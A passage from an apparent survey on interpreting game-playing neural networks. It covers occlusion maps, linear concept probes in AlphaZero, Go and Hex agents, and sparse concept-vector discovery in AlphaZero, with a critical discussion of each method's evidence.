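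The theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a piece that is either present or absent has only two, so the result does not directly cover these maps. The three-stone example shows that the same conflict can still occur. Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing a concrete question and querying the model directly. If the question is what happens without a piece, this amounts to occlusion. A complete list of interactions also gives the answer, because the terms containing C add up to −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, exactly the loss from removing C.

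Features that tend to occur together, such as the pawns in front of a castled king, are also hard to rank by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Two equally strong networks may therefore rank the same pawns differently, so one network's ranking is weak evidence about the game itself.

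### Illegal and untypical boards

Removing a black piece that shields Black's king can leave Black in check on White's turn, which the rules forbid. This is uncommon when only one piece is removed. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) calculated about 12 million piece values for each of two datasets by removing pieces. About 1% of the calculations failed, some because the positions were illegal and others because the engine behaved inconsistently. Shapley values require boards with many pieces missing, where illegal positions are harder to avoid. When one occurs, Spinnato gives the move to the other side or, if that fails, scores the board as a draw. Either repair can completely change a tactical position.

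Removing a stone from a Go board leaves the position legal, because it can only add empty points next to the remaining stones. But the new position may be unlike anything in the network's training, as the flattened outputs in KataGo showed. Networks such as AlphaGo Zero's also receive earlier positions, which will still contain the stone unless the researcher edits them too. Removing stones also can't measure how much a move depends on an empty point, although open space in the centre may be the whole reason for a shoulder hit. Adding a stone there would test this.

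### From a map to a test

A technically sound saliency map can still be consistent with several explanations of an agent's behavior. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, only three of which were backed by further experimental evidence. One popular explanation came from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. Maps often highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel remained but the highlighting changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle as well.

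In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The researchers conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it by themselves. They propose turning each map into a claim that names the highlighted concept, what the agent has supposedly learned and the resulting behaviour, and then changing the game in a way that could show the claim to be false.

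Razlighi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their chess model. They removed one piece or moved it to a neighbouring square, then used Stockfish to separate boards where the original move was still clearly best from boards where another move had become clearly best. The model kept its original move on 82.3% of the first group and 35.3% of the second. Copying the move from the most similar training position kept the original move on 36.2% and 32.1%, so the model was responding to what the change meant for the position. But it found the new best move only 39.5% of the time, so it often missed the consequences of the change.

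For a shoulder hit like Move 37, a researcher could use occlusion to list the stones that KataGo's preference for the move depends on, then predict which small changes to the position should weaken that preference and which should not. If the predictions hold, the preference depends on those parts of the board. This does not locate the idea in any layer, because every score here comes from comparing inputs with outputs, and two networks could depend on the same stones through different internal computations. The list does help researchers build the matched positions needed for studying activations, since it identifies which stones to change and which to leave alone.

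## Probing for strategic ideas that people already have names for

Once researchers know which pieces a move depends on, they can use probes to test whether a particular layer represents a known idea, such as a pinned pawn or an exposed king. Probes can show how much of a surprising move consists of ideas players already understand, but they can't find a strategic innovation directly, because someone has to label an idea before a probe can test for it.

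### Building a probe

Most later work follows the procedure in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which defines a concept as a function c that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The researchers took positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the ChessBase archive, removed duplicates, and computed every concept for every position. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right half the time.

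AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which adds its result to the activations it receives. With the network's weights frozen, the researchers fitted a linear probe g to the activations z after each block:

g(z) = w · z + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns this sum into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

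The second term makes the probe sparse by pushing most of its weights to zero. Without it, a probe could use all 16,384 numbers that a block outputs, 256 for each square, and fit coincidences in the training positions. The researchers scored numerical concepts by r², which is 0 for a probe no better than always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect one. They repeated this for a series of checkpoints to map when in training, and where in the network, each concept became readable.

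A high probe score is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept unless it is compared with controls. Some concepts can be read from the input without the network. The input marks every bishop, so a probe can almost always detect a bishop pair by giving each of the player's bishops a weight of 1 and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. Check is harder to detect this way because it depends on the attacker, its line to the king and the squares between them, and a weighted sum over squares can't capture how these combine. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input. They fitted others to an untrained network, because even random layers mix the input in many ways and a probe may find a useful mixture by chance.

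When a probe's score rises from one block to the next, the network has rearranged information about the board so that a weighted sum can extract it. No layer can contain more information about the board than the input does, because the network computes every layer from the input.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, including material, mobility and threats, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves. Their own concepts include whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent threatens mate in one, and whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

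AlphaZero had never seen a human game, yet the probes could reconstruct many of these concepts at least in part. For many of them, scores stayed low in every block until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly with depth and typically levelled off after the tenth block. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select a move or compute something they did not probe for. A strategic innovation could be in those later blocks, but the levelling off is equally consistent with ordinary move selection.

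For some concepts, probe accuracy fell later in training instead of leveling off. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later blocks. Its threats score became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations as training went on, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger still. AlphaZero may have learned a different concept of a threat, or it may have stopped storing the information in a form the probe could read.

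The researchers also examined the largest errors of an accurate probe, the one trained to predict Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network. These errors were the top 0.05%, or about 15 test positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the board as it stands and leaves captures to the search, so it still counted the queen, while AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected its loss. Most of the probe's largest disagreements with Stockfish's formula therefore came from a capture any beginner would notice rather than an unfamiliar idea.

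An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), also searched for patterns without using labels. It applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few patterns, using only non-negative numbers. This produced 36 factors for each block, and the researchers plotted each factor's strength on the board to see what it responded to. Some factors in early blocks were easy to recognise, such as one that marked the squares a player could reach by diagonal moves. Most factors in later blocks remained unexplained. An unexplained factor may be a new idea, a mixture of old ones or a by-product of choosing 36 factors, and the factorisation alone doesn't show which.

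### Go terms from teachers' comments

A programmer can write a test for a pinned pawn in chess, but not for influence in Go, the idea a fifth-line shoulder hit depends on most. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead used words from human comments as labels. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where volunteers annotated games that players sent in. Most were played on full-size boards, and those games had about 458,000 comments. For each position, a probe had to predict whether the comment contained one of 30 common Go terms. For comparison, the researchers also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

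They tested one network that learned by imitating human games and another, ELF OpenGo, that learned by reinforcement, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for several terms.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
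| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Probes for the reviewers' terms scored about 0.7 on average, against 0.96 or more for the four patterns. The probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers encode more abstract ideas, the kind people put into words.

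The evidence for this is weaker than the layer pattern suggests. Reviewers leave obvious things unmentioned, and they discuss moves that nobody played. A probe can also predict a word from the circumstances in which it is used. "Fuseki", the word for the opening, scored about 0.85, which a probe could achieve by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Even the ordinary word "opponents", which the researchers included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89. The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, although only one network had learned from people. How well a probe can predict a word may therefore depend more on how reviewers use it than on what either network has learned. However, the imitation network scored higher than an untrained copy of itself, so the scores are not all due to the labels.

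### Readable information that the network may not use

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of the study's nine concepts was the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

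They used a stricter control than an untrained network. They moved every cell of the board to a random place, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and trained a second probe on the result. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. A concept's selectivity is how much better the original probe performs than the probe trained on shuffled boards. Selectivity was high for most concepts but not for two that involve the edge of the board, possibly because these can occur in so few places that a probe can memorise them.

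The researchers tested play on boards that the agent would win if it used the concept correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Probes also detected dead cells less well than the other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a wasted move carries no penalty if the agent wins anyway.

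The agent began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve, and its search passed before its policy did. This order fits self-play, in which the network learns what the search discovers. A program can therefore use an idea at a checkpoint where no probe can find it. But Lovering and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the agent's play changed with them, so their results show only that representation and use develop at related times.

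A chess experiment from November 2026 more clearly separates representing a concept from using it to choose a move. Maia-2 is a transformer that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, using the same weights for every rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Yet Maia-2 found the best move in 14.4% of these positions at ratings below 1200 and in 89.4% at ratings of 1800 to 1999.

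Next they retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. Accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8% on new positions, and to 80.0% when the output layer was trained only on activations at the highest rating. The information needed for the better move was therefore present at low ratings, in a form that a single layer could read. The original network did not act on it, and a probe with 96% accuracy would not have revealed this.

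A probe's accuracy also does not measure how valuable a concept is to the network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained the small network inside Stockfish without any positions in which only one side had a bishop pair, and did the same for five other concepts. Removing the bishop-pair positions lowered its strength by 21.7 Elo points and removing the knight-pair positions lowered it by 10.0, although probes detected the two concepts about equally well. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the loss in strength. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not improve the correlation. Subtracting the accuracy on the network trained without the concept raised it to between 0.83 and 0.92, but six concepts are too few to tell how much better this method is.

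### Do human concepts fade in deep layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a result that seems to indicate where unfamiliar ideas might be. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is the position written as text, followed by a candidate move. They took six concepts from a suite of expert-labelled positions and fitted three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The concepts included knight outposts, control of the centre and the advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns.

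The best probes reached about 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, and guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play, drift towards "alien representations". If they are right, a search for strategic innovations should begin in those layers.

The deeper layers could also be discarding facts. The network's task is to rate the candidate move, so once it has used a knight's security to raise the rating, it doesn't need to carry that fact through to the last layer.

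Several details favour this duller explanation. The two more accurate kinds of probe read only the activations of the candidate move's token. By the last layers this token has to contain the move's rating, while information about the board may remain in the other 78 tokens. The third kind of probe read all 79 tokens, but it combined them using one fixed set of weights and was the least accurate, so its results don't show whether the information was still there.

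The early accuracy may not reflect human-like concepts either. The advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns is a kind of move, and the move token names the move, so a probe at layer 2 could recognise a push of the g-pawn from that token alone. A probe on the raw input would have shown whether it did, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither that control nor a probe on an untrained network.

Other networks don't show a general decline. Most concepts in AlphaZero levelled off instead of fading, and the Go reviewers' terms were easiest to read in later layers. In Hex, patterns that win the game at once were clearest in the final layers, while those that matter only in the long run were clearest in the middle layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of a Leela chess network, reports a related pattern. It read off the moves each layer would favour and found that their relation to Stockfish's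 concepts was erratic up to layer 5, then steady from layer 6 to layer 10. The early disorder may partly come from reading intermediate layers as if they were the final one.

Deep layers can also contribute to tactics that players already have names for. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer successor to Maia-2. Litman removed each attention head in turn, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and averaged the heads' depths, weighted by their effects. When the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks that attack the king and queen, but only about 0.3 layers deeper for the best other move in the same positions. Stronger play relied more on the deeper layers, and the knight fork, a tactic taught to beginners, was one of the things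 they contributed to most.

If the network is discarding facts, plain facts such as "there is a white knight on e5" should fade from the move token about as fast as strategic concepts do, and probes should still find those facts in the board tokens. If the deep layers hold unfamiliar ideas, they should contain information that predicts good moves and that no combination of known concepts can replace. Lomasov and colleagues tested neither prediction, but given the rest of the evidence, discarding is the more likely explanation for most of the decline.

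Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on standard chess could detect the same concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The probes were less accurate on these positions. The researchers describe the drop as 10–20% and attribute it to memorised patterns, but the drops in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. The network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so it is plausible that it represents the concepts more weakly there. But probes tend to lose accuracy on boards unlike those they were trained on, and with 40 positions per concept a difference of a few points could be chance.

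### Why a failed probe is not evidence of a new idea

Probing for more human concepts doesn't help find an idea that nobody has labelled. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) criticises the study of AlphaZero through human concepts for this reason, and instead looks for concept vectors without using labels.

A failed probe doesn't show that the network has found something new, because probes can fail for many reasons. The labels may be noisy, like the Go comments, or the researcher may have probed the wrong layer or token. The network may use a slightly different version of the concept. It may also have no need of the concept, as with dead cells in Hex, in which case the failure shows that the network lacks a concept people already have.

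The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Theirs compressed 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and reconstructed the position almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain whether White had a queen. Yet during training a linear probe became worse at reading this from them, while a small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend more closely. However, a more powerful probe may work out the concept itself from raw facts about the board. Researchers can check for this by giving the same probe the raw input and seeing how well it does.

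### Studying what known concepts leave unexplained

Probes and concept labels still help with a surprising move, because they show how much of it known concepts already explain. The 2021 version of the AlphaZero study predicted the value head's output from known concepts. Material explained much of the output early in training, and subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the evaluations of Stockfish's neural network with those of the hand-written function and explained some of the main differences. Using known concepts to explain a network's output also works for a single move.

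Suppose a network ranks a pawn sacrifice above the quiet move that strong players would choose. The researcher runs the value head on the position after each move and converts both predictions to log-odds of winning for the player who moved. In this invented example, the log-odds are 0.70 (a 67% chance of winning) after the sacrifice and 0.10 (52%) after the quiet move, so the researcher has a difference of 0.60 to explain.

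The researcher then takes many thousands of pairs of moves from ordinary positions and fits a linear model that predicts such differences from changes in known concepts. For the sacrifice, the model gives:

| Concept | Weight | Sacrifice minus quiet move | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material, in pawns | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Mobility, in legal moves | 0.04 | +5 | +0.20 |
| King safety, in points | 0.30 | +1 | +0.30 |
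| Predicted difference | | | 0.00 |
| Actual difference | | | +0.60 |
| Remainder | | | +0.60 |

Extra mobility and a safer king compensate for the lost pawn, which makes the sacrifice as good as the quiet move, but they don't explain why the network rates the sacrifice higher.

Whether a remainder of 0.60 is large depends on the model's usual errors. If its errors on unseen pairs of moves have a standard deviation of 0.25, the remainder is 2.4 standard deviations. If those errors are also normally distributed, about 80 in every 10,000 pairs would have a positive remainder at least this large, so one such case is only a reason to look further.

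The researcher next looks for a known concept missing from the list, starting with simple tactics because these caused AlphaZero's 12 outliers. If the sacrifice traps a rook, for example, the researcher adds "the opponent has a trapped rook" and refits the model. If the new concept gets a weight of 0.45 and the other weights barely change, the remainder falls to 0.15, well within the usual error. The sacrifice may still have surprised people, but it uses an idea they already have a name for.

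If the researcher finds no such concept, they can collect other moves with large positive remainders and check which ones a separate engine also supports. They can then compare the supported moves with ordinary moves to see what the activations for the supported moves have in common.

A linear model also leaves out interactions between concepts. The bishop pair, for example, is worth more in an open position, so part of a remainder may come from two familiar ideas working together. Adding products of concepts to the model can account for this, but a small remainder then needs careful interpretation, because a model with enough combinations might completely explain a move that no player would have suggested. In Move 37, every professional understood the shoulder hit and the influence in the centre, but combining them on the fifth line was a surprise.

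## Finding unnamed strategic ideas by comparing good and bad lines of play

Tree search can replace the labels that a probe needs when an idea has no name. In any position, the search rates one line of play above others, so a researcher can compare the network's activations along the preferred and rejected lines without knowing beforehand what the difference means. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) built a method on this principle in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* and revised it for a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They give Move 37 as an example of the knowledge they are looking for, but they worked on AlphaZero's chess network, whose internals the DeepMind members of the team could access.

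They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. To ensure usefulness, the method requires that another network be able to learn something from the concept. To exclude irrelevant information, it requires that the vector representing the concept have few nonzero weights.

### From a position to a set of lines

The researchers ran two versions of AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other. The researchers kept the positions where the two policy heads had different top moves, because many of these differences probably come from what the network learned late in training, which is more likely to be complex.

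They then ran a tree search from each position. The preferred line follows the search's top-ranked move at every step. An inferior line is another path through the same tree, with a lower value or fewer visits. When two lines have similar values and visits, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers discarded such pairs.

Two lines differ in many ways unrelated to strategy, and comparing the preferred line with several others filters out some of these differences. The researchers also used inferior lines that branch off later, after the preferred line's first move, its second and so on. The last branch came five steps before the end of the preferred line, so that every inferior line was reasonably long. They recorded the activations of one layer at each step of every line.

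Because the method compares whole lines, it can find what Schut and colleagues call dynamic concepts, which motivate a sequence of moves, unlike a bishop pair, which is visible in a single position. In one of their examples, White is attacking Black's king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays the quiet queen move Qc1 and begins regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board, which takes many moves. This is the only plan it finds that keeps White's advantage.

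### Fitting a direction to the lines

Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those at step t of an inferior line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σ |vᵢ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t and every inferior line

The inequalities require the preferred line to score at least as high as the others at every step. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most weights to zero, as in the sparse probes. If the concept concerns only one player, the researchers use only every second step.

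As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which all the weights are zero. Every line then scores zero, so every inequality holds and the sum is as small as possible. The journal article has the same inequalities, and the preprint's appendix mentions only a standard solver. The researchers did obtain working vectors, so their code must have excluded zero. The usual method is to require the preferred line to score higher by a margin of at least 1. The size of the margin affects the length of v but not its direction. Programmers often add slack as well, which lets a few inequalities fail with a penalty.

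Here is a small example with a margin of 1 and invented numbers. The layer has three activations, and each line has two steps.

| | Preferred line | Inferior line A | Inferior line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Step 2 | (4, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 4) |

Against line A alone, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The preferred line scores 1.5 and then 2.0, while line A scores 0.5 and then 1.0. But line B also scores 1.5 at the first step, so this vector can't separate it from the preferred line. With both inferior lines in the problem, the solution becomes v = (0.25, 0.5, 0), which gives these scores:

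| | Preferred line | Inferior line A | Inferior line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Step 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The third activation gets no weight because it is higher in the preferred line in two of the four comparisons and lower in the other two.

Some plans aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line has to score lower. With the same lines, this produces the same vector with its signs flipped. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether a plan gains something or prevents its opposite, so a person has to decide which interpretation makes sense.

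### Why a fitted vector is weak evidence

The layers in which Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts have 16,384 activations, while a preferred line of ten steps gives at most about 60 inequalities. With so many more weights than inequalities, some vector will almost always satisfy all of them, even if the "preferred" line is chosen at random, and one such vector will have no more nonzero weights than there are inequalities. So finding a sparse vector does not by itself show that the network has a concept.

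The vector may also separate the lines only because it represents how well the player is doing. The search prefers lines that lead to better positions, and any layer that feeds the value head has to carry information about who is winning, so a direction that represents only this information would satisfy the inequalities in most positions. Discarding pairs with similar values makes the problem worse, because in the remaining pairs one line is clearly better for the player. A researcher could check for this by measuring how closely v matches the direction that most affects the value head.

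The choice of layer also matters. Schut and colleagues focused on layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23, in the policy head. They expected late layers to hold more complex concepts and to influence the policy more, and a comparison with human games pointed to the same two layers. Lomasov and colleagues found known concepts harder to read in deep layers, but perhaps only because the network no longer needs them there. Layer 23 is also so close to the output that a vector in it may represent a preference for certain moves rather than the reason for it.

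### Tests on concepts with names

Schut and colleagues first tried the fitting procedure on concepts people had already labelled. They fitted a vector to examples with and without the concept, then measured how well it satisfied the same kind of inequality on held-out examples. In layer 19, test accuracy was 0.99 for the presence of particular pieces, 0.92 for the Strategic Test Suite (a set of chess positions grouped by strategic theme), and 0.76 for the concepts in Stockfish's evaluation function.

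These figures are approximate. The preprint's appendix gives a different result for the strategic themes, and the preprint gives the share of examples kept for testing as 20% in one place and 10% in another. The result for pieces is the least informative of the three, because the network's input already marks every piece. The themes are a better test, since no single square of the input shows them. A random vector would get half the comparisons right on average, so 0.76 means the procedure only partly recovered Stockfish's concepts.

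The procedure also found good vectors from relatively few examples. Discovery depends on this because it starts with the search tree of a single position. In the tests, however, a person had already established that the examples shared a concept. In discovery, the only label is which line the search rated higher, and one line may be better than another for several unrelated reasons. The tests therefore support the fitting procedure, but they don't show that the examples used in discovery share a single concept.

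In the preprint, the researchers also added concept vectors to the network's activations to see how its play changed. They present this steering experiment as evidence that the vectors affect the network's choices. All the vectors came from human-labelled strategic themes, and the preprint reports no steering with discovered concepts. The main text of the journal article doesn't include any steering experiments.

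A labelled theme is easier to test by steering because the researcher knows what to expect. For example, steering toward knight outposts should make the network more likely to put a knight on an outpost. For an unnamed concept, the researcher can at least predict that removing the vector will make the surprising move less likely. That prediction is testable, but the public evidence that such vectors change play covers only ideas that players already know.

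### Can another network learn from the vector?

Many candidate vectors fit only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn from the positions, called prototypes, that each vector picked out.

A search from a position gives a preferred line and an inferior one. The position is a prototype if the vector v scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Some positions will pass this test even if v is meaningless. If the steps were independent, a random vector would pass a five-step comparison in one of every 32 positions, or about 3,000 times in 100,000. Successive positions in a line resemble one another, so the true rate would be higher. A long list of prototypes is therefore not evidence for a concept until something else shows that they belong together.

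The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, which can play chess but should not yet know the concept. The researchers measure its knowledge by agreement, the share of prototypes on which its policy head and the teacher's have the same top move. They choose the latest checkpoint that agrees with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then split the prototypes at random and adjust the student's weights to reduce

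loss = Σ KL(teacher's policy, student's policy)

over the training half of the split, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of move probabilities. Finally, they measure agreement again on the prototypes the student has not seen. A student that had merely memorised its training positions would not improve on these.

According to the article, the 20% rule removed 97.6% of the concepts, probably because even fairly weak checkpoints agreed with the teacher more than 20% of the time on most candidates. If so, the rule keeps concepts whose prototypes are hard for a partly trained network, which is sensible in a search for advanced ideas. But a position can also be hard because it requires deep calculation, even if it involves no unfamiliar concept.

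The article shows results for a student taken after 16,000 training iterations. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher on unseen prototypes at a level that AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again using the teacher's moves as the answers. These students improved much less.

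This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that any lessons from a stronger player would have helped equally. It also helps guard against a vector that represents only "this player is doing well". Most positions would match such a vector, so its prototypes would resemble a random sample and should teach the student little more than random positions would.

The results are less clear about whether the student learned one specific concept. Students trained on prototypes also did better than the comparison students on *random* positions. The concept may be useful in many positions, or the prototypes may just be more instructive than average. Training the student on prototypes of a different concept, matched for difficulty, or on prototypes chosen by a random vector would help to separate these explanations. The article states that a random vector would bring no improvement, but the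 baseline it plots uses random positions instead.

The student may also have lacked ordinary chess knowledge. In the earlier probing study of AlphaZero, many human concepts were hard to read from the activations before about 32,000 training steps. If the two training runs are comparable, a student at 16,000 iterations could have improved partly by learning things every club player knows. The test shows that the surviving vectors select useful positions, but not that they represent new ideas. To check for novelty, the researchers compared the vectors with human games and then gave prototypes to four grandmasters.

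### The bishop move to g5

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White is about to play its ninth move. The grandmaster who studied the position chose 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which invites Black to chase the bishop away with the pawn move 9...h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway.

White has used two moves to reach e3, while Black has used one to push the pawn. The grandmaster would have reached the same position immediately, also with Black to move, but with Black's pawn on h7 instead of h6. AlphaZero's main line shows how much this difference matters.

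Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and on move 12 White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's knight then moves to g4, exposing the queen to Black's bishop. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4), and after the bishop takes the queen, White recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven, and continues to develop with no immediate way to win the material back.

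With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and the sacrifice leaves White better, but the same sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, describes a second benefit of provoking the pawn. After the immediate 9.Be3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights on f3, moving the other knight to h5 and then pushing the f-pawn to f5, but that push is weaker if the h-pawn has already moved.

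Provoking a pawn weakness is a standard technique, and players know that a queen sacrifice can work. As with Move 37, the surprise is in combining familiar ideas, here by provoking the weakness at move 9 so that a long-term queen sacrifice will be sound at move 13.

The same vector also selects a position in which White plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2. The move prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's own king on b1, where players normally avoid opening up lines. AlphaZero's line continues to move 32 and includes a knight sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic or preventive ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that the exact connection between the two positions is not obvious. Their description would also fit many good moves unrelated to this vector.

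To learn more about the concept, the researchers built a graph that links discovered vectors to vectors for known concepts. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The discovered concept has a positive outgoing link to White's space, a Stockfish concept that measures how much room the pieces have, but the link in the other direction is negative. The researchers attribute this to the plan gaining space, which is easier when White has little to begin with. Links with recapture are positive in both directions, perhaps because White wins material back later in these lines.

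The space link fits the b4 plan, which is meant to open the position and gain room. Neither link explains 9.Bg5 well. The researchers identify the pawn on h6 as the critical element there, and it matters because it exposes Black's king. The space node may also be inexact, because vectors for Stockfish's concepts had an average test accuracy of only 0.76. The graph can help researchers choose which known ideas to examine first, but a link does not establish what the new vector represents.

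### Concept or calculation?

The Lichess post raises a simpler objection to calling 9.Bg5 a new concept. Players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss one critical move later in the line. Here that move is 13.hxg4, which gives up the queen four moves after 9.Bg5. A grandmaster who did not see that far would have little reason to prefer 9.Bg5, however well they understood pawn weaknesses. AlphaZero might then differ from the grandmaster in depth of calculation rather than in concepts.

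In AlphaZero, the search calculates the line and the network evaluates each position the search reaches. The network may therefore evaluate the position after 13.hxg4 as giving White enough for the queen, even if its activations at move 9 contain no sign of the coming sacrifice. The vector has to score the preferred line higher from the first step, but many small differences between 9.Bg5 and another move could produce that higher score at move 9.

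It would help to know which part of the program prefers 9.Bg5, but the article gives only the line of play, without the measurements that would separate policy, value and search. The method selects positions where the earlier and later policy heads have different top moves, which does not establish that the later policy prefers 9.Bg5 without search.

### How precisely the vector locates the idea

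The concept is located in the sense that it corresponds to a fixed direction in one layer. Anyone with access to the network can compute the concept's score for a new position, which a verbal description doesn't allow. The direction is also more specific than a list of important pieces, because it identifies particular internal activations. But concluding that it is the idea behind the move requires three assumptions.

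The method can find a concept only if a weighted sum of activations expresses it, and the researchers acknowledge that they may miss nonlinear concepts. The method may also capture only a local version of a broader idea, because the fitting procedure favors vectors with few weights. The network is convolutional, and each activation in layer 19 belongs to one square of the board. A general idea such as "provoke a weakness in front of the king" can occur on either side of the board, so a vector for it would need weights on many squares. The procedure will favor a vector with weights on only the few squares that matter in the position it started from.

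Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, found that image classifiers' vectors for "striped" changed depending on whether the striped objects in the examples were on the left or the right. When red objects in the examples were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and tests for one concept also responded to the other. Vectors for the same concept could also be inconsistent across layers. To check whether a vector in AlphaZero depends on location, a researcher could reflect prototypes from left to right, using only positions where castling is no longer possible. If the score stays similar after reflection, the vector probably represents something more general than a pattern on fixed squares.

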